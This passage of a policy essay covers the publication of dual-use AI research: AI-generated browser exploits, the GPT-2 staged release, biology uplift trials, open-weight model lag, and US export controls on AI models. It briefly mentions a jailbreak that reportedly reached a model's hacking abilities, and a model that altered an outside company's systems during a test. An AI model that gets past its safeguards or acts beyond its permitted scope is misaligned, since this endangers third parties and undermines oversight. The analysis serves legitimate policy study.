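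However, a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect users who update late. That precaution worked better when few people had the skill to turn a patch into an attack. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working attacks from eight of them without help. It also built eight attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, for which it had no source code.

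An open-weight model can now do similar work. The non-profit Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Firefox fixes that were visible in the public code but had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of research summaries, puts the cost of a working attack at about $1,000. According to the Russian report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on a person's computer. About $100,000 of similar work on Google's Chrome produced no working attack.

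Epoch AI followed coordinated disclosure by telling Mozilla about an unpublished flaw that the model had used in every attack. Mozilla closed it on 27 October, two days before Epoch AI's report appeared. But the experiment means that even in computer security, publication favours defenders only if the patch reaches users before an attacker can exploit the flaw. Defenders used to have days or weeks to do this, and for Firefox they may now have less than a day.

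### Whether harms from AI can be patched

When attackers use AI to find a flaw in software, its maker can still repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many other misuses of AI exploit ordinary social life. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and very old. A company can require staff to call back before they transfer money, but each company has to adopt the rule, and families are unlikely to.

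Detection is the closest thing to a general patch, but it has limits. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, partly to learn how to detect them. When the team filtered out the articles its detector recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many such examples. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way. Even an accurate detector may be impractical. Catching an imitated voice would require monitoring private telephone calls, and the detector would sometimes flag a real caller as fake.

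In biology, the answer varies by case. Microsoft's team could arrange a fix for DNA screening software before publishing because a limited number of companies run it. No software update can protect people from the poisons that the drug-discovery model proposed.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot patch copies people have downloaded, but defenders can use those copies too. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, in The Next Web, reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos, a critic of open release, replies that a hospital, unlike a gang of extortionists, cannot change its tactics in a week. Both may be right, since a technology company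 with its own security staff can adopt a new defence much faster than a hospital can.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their analysis, which they call preliminary, rests on reasoning about examples. They argue that the defenders of large online platforms employ many AI researchers and are therefore the most likely to discover a result on their own. Publishing the result then adds little to their defence, even if that defence is good.

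### The staged release of GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI feared that people would use its language model GPT-2 to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news, so it released smaller versions first and held back the largest. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using a common name for coordinated disclosure in computer security. But in computer security, the delay gives a company time to patch a specific flaw. No patch could stop readers from believing a well-written fake article, so it was unclear what had to happen before OpenAI could release the largest version.

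The critics also drew the comparison with computer security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious group could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, said that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month. The Grover team published its code and dataset, at first sent the larger model's weights to researchers who asked, and released them openly several months later. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first argued that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he wrote that such models did carry dangers and should be available for that reason, so that researchers could study misuse and guard against it.

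The students showed that withholding the weights gives limited protection once the method is public. They did not show that an ordinary spammer could have rebuilt the model, or that the students themselves would have thought of the method without OpenAI's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe argue more generally that many groups may be able to recreate a model from a paper, while very few outside the field could have had the original idea. If so, OpenAI withheld weights that skilled people could recreate but published a method they could not have devised themselves.

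OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have prevented some misuse, or the model may have been too weak to attract criminals, but nobody could tell without a comparison group. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted at the time that people disagreed about what delay achieves. Sceptics expected someone else to release an equivalent model, while supporters thought even a temporary delay could help if people used it to build defences.

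Z.ai tried a shorter delay in August 2026. It postponed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This was closer to coordinated disclosure than the GPT-2 release was, since the partners could use the model to look for repairable flaws. But two weeks is very little time to find and repair them, and the Firefox attacks came after the release.

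### Two experiments with novice biologists

Researchers can directly measure marginal risk, meaning what AI adds to a person's abilities, by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to the two groups. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless. The 77 people in the AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests.

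The main test was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although that difference could be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis planned after the results were in, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI hinders people, to 2.62.

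The models may have made a difference that the trial failed to detect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. Far fewer did, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results do make a very large effect unlikely, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would first have to set up.

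*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, reported a very different result. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. The study tested beginners on eight sets of problems that people can solve at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, worked on longer coding tasks, usually one each, with or without AI.

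On three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, beginners with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. But Zhang and colleagues gave the beginners ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this result is weaker evidence about expertise than it seems. A few participants also found some of the questions online.

Both experiments used much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the difference comes from the tasks. Participants in the computer study needed only a correct answer to succeed, whereas those in the laboratory had to keep cells alive and free of contamination by hand. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description.

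Beginners also have trouble judging a model's answers. In the laboratory, the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for one task, and people who knew little biology had trouble noticing the errors. The experts who write test questions use the right technical terms and include the relevant details, but a beginner with a failed experiment may not know what to ask. In the computer study, the models working alone often scored higher than the people using them.

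The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that models outperform experts with doctorates at solving laboratory problems in writing. This finding is compatible with both experiments and suggests that models have enough knowledge to help, but that beginners have difficulty putting it into practice. Practice with AI, or software that watches the work and corrects it, might reduce that difficulty. Neither experiment tested the much stronger models of 2026, so their results may already be out of date.

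### How far open models trail closed ones

If a company withholds a model's weights, the protection lasts until someone else releases an equally capable open model. Epoch AI estimated that this takes four months on average, using an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it identified the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the one it is catching up with. An earlier analysis, running to October 2025, found a gap of about three months.

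Open models probably lag further behind closed ones than public tests suggest. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. Companies also keep some of their most capable models to themselves. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

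The gap between open and closed models also depends on the ability being measured. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open models released in mid-2026 matched the hacking ability of closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the delay had been six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Open models may take longer to catch up on the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Moonshot's Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at developing attacks.

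Soon afterwards, though, GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release widely. Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in warning people about open ones, but Epoch AI also found GLM-5.3 highly capable in its Firefox experiment.

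These gaps set the length of the "adaptation buffer" in which Toner wants defenders to prepare. A few months were very valuable to Mozilla, which fixed more than a year's worth of bugs in a single month. The same time would be much less useful to a hospital that replaces its computers every ten years, or against a danger for which nobody has a defence. Defenders also need early access to the model, as Mozilla had, because withholding it from everyone would delay attacks without preparing anybody for them.

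The gap stays short partly because several capable developers, many of them Chinese, continue to release weights, and it would grow if they stopped. A company that cites the gap as a reason to release its own model is therefore arguing that someone else will publish anyway, an argument Shevlane and Dafoe reject. The argument is stronger for a company with no influence over its competitors than for a government that could negotiate with the competitors' governments.

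### Evidence on papers, weights and access

Most of this evidence concerns finished models. The two novice experiments tested the effect of access to a model, but they did not compare the danger of releasing its weights with that of offering it online with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the safeguards, so removing those safeguards may add little risk. Releasing weights would matter more if closed models were better protected.

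The evidence on weights is mainly the lag estimates and the tests of GLM-5.3. These show what someone who downloads such a model could do, but not how many criminals have done it.

The examples involving papers are the GPT-2 replication and, in a sense, the Firefox work, where the publication was a public code change. To find out how much that publication helped, a researcher would have to compare the same model's attempts on the same browser with and without access to the published fixes.

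One part of Zhang and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing the effect of a scientific paper. For a virology task, they gave both groups the published article on which the task was based, so the comparison could show only whether AI helps beginners use an article they already have. If AI explains difficult research to people who could not have followed it by themselves, it extends the Goldilocks zone to less capable attackers, and even papers published decades ago become more dangerous. Reviewers would then have to consider what help a paper's future readers will have, as well as who reads it today.

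In a better study, researchers would randomly choose who sees the paper. They could recruit people skilled enough to apply a new method but unlikely to invent it, and set them a harmless task that resembles an attack. One group would get no new material, another the paper, a third the paper and code, and a fourth the paper, code and weights. The researchers would divide a separate set of people trying to defend against the attack in the same way. They would record how long each person took as well as who succeeded, because publication may only speed up work that would have succeeded anyway.

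Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people per group to detect a rise in success from roughly 19% to 40%. Four groups of attackers and four of defenders would therefore need about 600 people, and more if the task proved as hard as theirs did.

A conference could also run a real-world experiment. Researchers who study software attacks could agree to let the organisers publish a random half of their papers at once and the rest three months later. Security companies, which already record attacks, could then measure how soon attackers used each method and how soon a defence appeared. This might work for software because software attacks are common, unlike biological ones. But it would miss most of the effect of a paper like the university team's, since any harm from cheaper training would probably come long after the three months.

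## Export controls and free speech, from encryption to AI models

American export law often gives more weight to whether an author intends to publish a result than to what an attacker could do with it. Most published technology falls outside the controls on dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civil and military uses. A company that keeps the same technology private may need a licence before a foreign colleague can see it. This distinction dates from the Cold War. In June 2026, the Commerce Department stretched the controls to cover online access to two AI models.

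### The fundamental research exclusion

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from open scientific work. In 1982, the Defense Department objected to papers scheduled for an engineering conference in San Diego, and the authors withdrew about 100 of them. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported the same year that very little technology had leaked through open science and that the United States gained more security from scientific progress than from secrecy.

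President Reagan largely adopted that view in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), signed in September 1985 and still in force. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, not proprietary research or product development. If national security requires control of federally funded research, the government should classify it. Officials may not impose a lesser restriction unless a statute allows one, as the Atomic Energy Act does for "restricted data".

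The Commerce Department later put this idea into its export rules. According to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' analyses, dual-use controls do not apply to technology that results from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. A separate exclusion covers material already public, such as books, patents and files anyone can download. An author may also send a manuscript to a foreign journal without a licence. European law makes a similar distinction, and Fouchier and the Dutch government disagreed about how it applied to his H5N1 paper.

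American universities rely on the exclusion mainly because of the rule on deemed exports. If a laboratory in Boston shows controlled technology to a doctoral student from China, the law treats this as an export to China, even though nothing has left the country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or refugees. Without the exclusion, a university would have to check the nationality of everyone in a laboratory against the control list before a group meeting.

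### A university project and a company project

Suppose a Chinese doctoral student joins the university team that is developing the cheaper training method. The team plans to publish, and nobody has restricted what it may publish or who may take part, so the student needs no licence to work on the method. Then a chip company offers to fund the project if it can veto the paper. If the team accepted, it would lose the exclusion, even though the people and the method would be the same. The team would keep the exclusion if the company asked only to review the draft and remove its own trade secrets.

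| Project | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|
| The university team intends to publish everything | Yes |
| The sponsor can veto the paper or bar foreign students | No |
| The team publishes the method but keeps the weights | Yes for the method, no for the weights |
| The team uses a manufacturer's confidential chip designs | Yes for the results, no for the designs |
| Company researchers are free to publish and intend to | Yes |
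| A company keeps its method secret | No |

A project without the exclusion needs a licence only if the technology is on the control list for the country concerned, or if the rules restrict the recipient or intended use. Most AI algorithms are not on the list, so a company can usually discuss them with its foreign engineers. The exclusion would matter much more if the government listed them.

The exclusion gives cautious researchers an incentive to publish. A team that withholds its weights because they might be dangerous loses the exclusion for those weights, but would keep it by posting them for anyone to download. Structured access has the same problem. Biologists who receive Microsoft's sensitive protein data must sign a confidentiality agreement, so the data does not count as public under the export rules. Researchers who accept such limits for security reasons could lose the exclusion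 for their own results. The rule protects science from government secrecy, but it was not designed for scientists who want to share selectively.

### Pressure on the exclusion in 2025 and 2026

Many American politicians now see open university research as a weakness that China exploits. Mondaq traces the change to the last week of the first Trump administration, when Trump issued a presidential memorandum telling agencies to protect research from misappropriation. The Biden administration agreed with the memorandum's premise and required research security programmes at universities that receive federal money.

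US federal agencies tightened research security in 2025 and 2026. The National Science Foundation restricted awards to people and institutions linked to certain foreign talent recruitment programmes, and made research security training compulsory. The Department of Education opened a new portal in early 2026 for universities to report foreign gifts and contracts, then brought in the State Department to help review the reports. The Defense Department announced stronger security measures for the fundamental research it funds.

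In February 2026, two congressional committee chairmen wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor who had allegedly worked with a Chinese researcher on a NASA-funded project. About 58 of the professor's joint papers acknowledged Energy Department support, and 31 of those were with a Chinese centre on a US trade blacklist. The export exclusion would normally protect the published results of such work, but the chairmen relied on a different law, which restricts NASA's funding of cooperation with China.

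Some members of Congress want to go further. A bill introduced in both chambers in September 2025 would deny universities federal money for fundamental research with many Chinese institutions, including universities that support China's national defence. A proposed amendment to the 2026 defence bill, which Congress did not adopt, would have required universities to track some researchers after they left and report any later work with designated foreign organisations.

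None of these measures changes the wording of the exclusion. They work mainly through funding and reporting, so a university could lose a grant over a collaboration that export law permits. Like the rules on pathogens, they put much less pressure on a company that pays for its own research.

### The encryption dispute

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, the United States listed strong encryption as a munition, and the State Department controlled its export, as it did for conventional weapons. Intelligence agencies worried that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide their communications.

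Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it online. The rules required him to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence first, or face civil and criminal penalties, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*. He sued the government in 1995. The next year, a federal judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech protected by the First Amendment.

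Under the rules, the State Department let anyone export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code of several encryption programs, but refused to let the engineer Philip Karn export a disk containing the same code. Officials reasoned that the disk was ready to use, while somebody would have to type in the code from the book. That obstacle was small, and supporters of encryption later printed whole programs as books so that people abroad could scan them.

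In November 1996, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list, which has lighter controls. SAN credits Bernstein's victory in court, although software companies had also lobbied hard because they were losing sales abroad. Bernstein continued his case against the new rules. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held two to one that the rules were unconstitutional because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not let applicants ask a court to review a refusal.

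The full court withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules again in January 2000, and the rehearing never produced a judgment. Bernstein's case ended a few years later on a technicality. In 2000, another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger that the First Amendment protects source code. But it also said that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses, and it did not decide whether the encryption rules were valid.

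Supporters of open AI see the episode as a warning. Controls hurt American companies while foreign programmers wrote their own encryption, and the technology, freed from those controls, now protects banking and private messages. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, a 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Sherman argues more broadly that controls on digital goods such as software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

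Supporters of controls can point out that Bernstein never won a final appellate judgment and that the government slowed the spread of strong encryption for years. Encryption also mostly protects the people who use it, whereas a model that attacks software can harm people who have never heard of it. The encryption dispute is good evidence that software leaks across borders, but it provides little evidence about whether leaking a hacking model would do more harm than good, or how a court would treat weights that no person wrote.

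### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created the first export control on model weights. A developer would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with exceptions for companies from the United States and some close allies. That threshold is 100 times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training altogether.

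Open-weight models were exempt, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. A closed model was also exempt if it was no more powerful than the best open one, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. Officials judged that, at the time, the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that several analysts called the open-weight exemption a loophole, since a developer could avoid the control by publishing its model's weights.

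The exemption is easier to defend on legal grounds than on security grounds. Once weights are public, licensing can no longer keep anyone from getting them, and a ban on posting them would raise the constitutional question that Bernstein's case left open. It also makes sense not to restrict weak closed models when a foreign buyer can download a better one.

More efficient training would have weakened this threshold, as it would weaken MIRI's limits. The university team's method would cut the operations needed to train a model from 2 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁵, and the team could publish that method freely under the research exclusion.

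In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Officials therefore never found out whether they could run a licensing system for model weights.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Thirteen months later, the same administration imposed a much stricter control on one company, Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either of its two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, while Fable 5 was a public version with more safeguards. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States as well as customers abroad.

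Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company without publishing a rule. The department had used such letters before to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China. HSF Kramer, a law firm, reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

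The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. Another American company had told officials that researchers could use one to reach the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, disputes the danger. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

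Outsiders cannot easily check this argument about marginal risk because the government did not publish its evidence. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem. However, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it does so through a transparent, fair statutory process grounded in technical facts. It objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, since no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

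### Why lawyers called the letter novel

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

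Both grounds require that something be exported. Earlier controls applied to chips and, briefly, to weights, but Anthropic sent its customers neither. Customers typed questions and received answers from models running on computers the company controlled. Mayer Brown points out that the department had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the department power over remote access to controlled items, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

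It is also unclear whether a model is "technology". The 2018 act defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using something else, and the letter named no such item. The regulations' definition includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and cannot have referred to systems like Fable 5. The government could argue that a hacking model supplies the information needed to develop an attack program, but many ordinary reference services would then also be technology.

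The letter's geographical scope was just as unusual. The regulation on military intelligence covers particular countries, while the letter required a licence for every foreign person everywhere, including an engineer from Canada. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide control justified by that concern.

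### The end of the controls and the lawsuit

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second. It let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign staff and for certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees. The partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed under the original restriction. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access around the world.

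Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, had already sued the government. It asked a court to cancel the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers under the statute. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review of agency action, so a challenger usually has to argue that the agency exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. Once the controls were gone, the government could also argue that nothing remained for the court to decide. The government had avoided a final ruling in the *Progressive* case and in Bernstein's by dropping or loosening the restriction first.

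The shutdown lasted 18 days but may have affected customers for longer. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that foreign governments and companies learned from it not to depend on American AI. China's Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that customers anywhere could run it on their own machines. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a new model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence, but the models would have taken more than a day to train, so the order can at most have influenced the timing and marketing of their release.

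They also claim that a ban on foreign nationals would lock most engineers at American laboratories out of their own best models, because up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad. This overstates the effect, since many of those born abroad have become citizens or permanent residents, whom export law does not count as foreign persons. Even so, a laboratory that lost a fifth of its engineers at once would struggle to fix the fault that had worried the government.

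AI companies have begun to prepare for similar orders. Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. Checking this information would let a company obey the next order without shutting out Americans, but users of capable models might then have to prove their nationality.

### Voluntary review of new models

The letter arrived ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a gentler procedure. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a developer may submit a model for evaluation against a classified benchmark. If officials designate it a "covered frontier model" because of its hacking ability, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. Officials can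 help choose those partners, but the order gives no criteria for choosing them.

The order says it creates no licensing requirement. However, HSF Kramer doubts that a company can safely refuse to take part now that the department has shown it can impose export controls within hours. Anthropic received the letter even though it had given the government a preview of its models before release. Later in June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to SAN, officials approved each customer's access. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step.

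A White House official confirmed that the administration finished the detailed framework in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to release the framework. It was still secret on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

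Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University objects to the reported exemption. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during a test. Meta plans to release the weights of the next version. MacCarthy sees no sense in giving that version less scrutiny because more people will be able to download it.

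A common objection is that testing an open model's safeguards achieves little because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them or by training a copy on their answers. That comparison is a little too generous to open models, since a closed model's developer can watch for such attempts and cut off the user. A better reason for testing is that reviewers can measure what a model can do without its safeguards while the developer can still decide not to release it. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was too short, but it shows that a developer of open models can use the time before release.

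A practical reason for the exemption may be that open models were less capable than the best closed ones when officials wrote the framework. That reason was weaker by October, when GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at developing browser attacks.

### Whether model weights are speech

The First Amendment protects a research paper about AI as fully as any other scientific publication. A rule that stopped the university team from publishing would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, and American courts presume such bans unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication threatened grave and almost immediate harm. In 1971 it failed to show this when it tried to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Any harm from a cheaper training method would come later, through models other people built with it, so the government would find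 that standard very hard to meet. The proposed ban on algorithm research would face the same obstacle in America.

Weights are harder to classify. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights serve mainly as instructions for a machine. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare article about a 2024 California safety bill, develops the argument. Weights are produced by a training process rather than written by a person, and nobody can read them. Specialists needed months and a great deal of computing to begin to understand what happens inside one medium-sized model. The Supreme Court protects conduct as expression when someone intends a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it. A file of billions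 of numbers seems to fail both tests.

Another article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because developers build them out of human expression and they produce expression in turn. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means that works. If weights are only partly expressive, or are a tool for expression, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would then need an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, and could not restrict much more speech than that purpose requires.

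The purpose of a rule may therefore matter more than how a court classifies model weights. The article on the California bill accepts that a law against AI systems that criticise the government would be unconstitutional. But it compares a safety rule to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which stops protesters from burning effigies but is not aimed at protest. A control on any model able to attack power stations would resemble the fire ban, while a control on models that discuss computer security would be closer to censorship, even if officials had the same danger in mind.

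The argument that nobody can read weights is also limited, because researchers study weights to learn how models work and publish them so that others can check their results. A scientist who posts a small model with a deliberate flaw, along with a paper about the flaw, is communicating with other scientists. Courts could protect that release without giving a company a general right to distribute a frontier model.

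### Licensing with safeguards

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes that any system for licensing weights include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. A government could then license weights without waiting for courts to settle that question. The protections would make the system more likely to survive a legal challenge, and fairer to developers even if nobody brought one.

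Courts worked out the usual protections in cases about other licences. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a board that approved films before cinemas could show them, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, and placed the burden of proof on the censor. Other cases require clear standards, so that an official cannot refuse a licence merely out of dislike for the applicant. A licensing office for weights could meet these requirements in the following way:

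- It publishes the abilities or test scores above which a developer needs a licence.
- It decides within a fixed period, such as 30 days.
- It gives written reasons for a refusal and has to prove the danger.
- The developer can go to court, where a judge can examine secret evidence in private if necessary.

These demands are close to what Bloomfield and colleagues want for pathogen data. The last two would also reverse the usual burden of proof under dual-use rules. That would help a developer with a borderline model, but it might leave the government unable to stop a release that it suspects, but cannot yet show, is dangerous.

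The June letter would have failed most of these tests. It set no standard that another developer could follow, and Anthropic says it gave no details of the security concern. The voluntary framework has a time limit, but a developer cannot know in advance whether its model will pass a classified benchmark, and cannot easily dispute the result. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department publish technical thresholds in a temporary category it keeps for new technologies. Some of the test questions could still be secret so that developers cannot train models on them.

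### Where controls on open weights could still work

Export controls cannot remove model weights from computers that already have them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that the controls can still reduce risk if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint is before publication, while the developer has the only copy.

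The exclusion for published material currently keeps the Commerce Department from controlling model weights that have been published, but the department wrote that exclusion and has made exceptions to it. Some published encryption software remains controlled unless its source code is also public. Since 2020, the department has also controlled files posted online that a 3D printer or similar machine can use to make the main part of a gun, though not books or general discussion about guns. A machine can run weights directly, as it can these files, so the department could try to write a similar exception for models with dangerous abilities. A court would then have to decide how far the First Amendment protects weights, because the rule would restrict publication itself.

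Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the main benefit of openness. That would be a serious loss for a model that is useful to thousands of small laboratories and poses almost no danger. For the few models that can do great harm, checking users may be the purpose of the rule, which would turn an open release into structured access.

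Governments can also act after publication, against the companies that distribute and run models. Most users find weights on a site such as Hugging Face and rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. MacCarthy argues that a ban could cover those services and push a dangerous model onto the fringes of the internet, where ordinary companies would not look for it. He compares this to gun control laws, which reduce harm even though some criminals disobey them. The comparison works for opportunistic criminals and for harms that grow with the number of users, but much less well for an organised group that needs only one copy and can run it on its own hardware.

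Controlling distributors is also the main way the United States can restrict foreign open models, since American export rules do not bind a Chinese company that posts its own work from China. Some politicians want to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called sanctions a possibility, according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. American sanctions law exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and a company could argue that model weights qualify.

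Even a successful ban would apply only where American law does, so a European university or the developer could still keep a copy online. MacCarthy therefore wants the United States and China to cooperate against a few clearly defined dangers, as they already do against online fraud. He thinks the United States would have more to bargain with if every model, open or closed, had to pass a safety review before entering the American market.

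## Who should decide: researchers, companies, funders or governments

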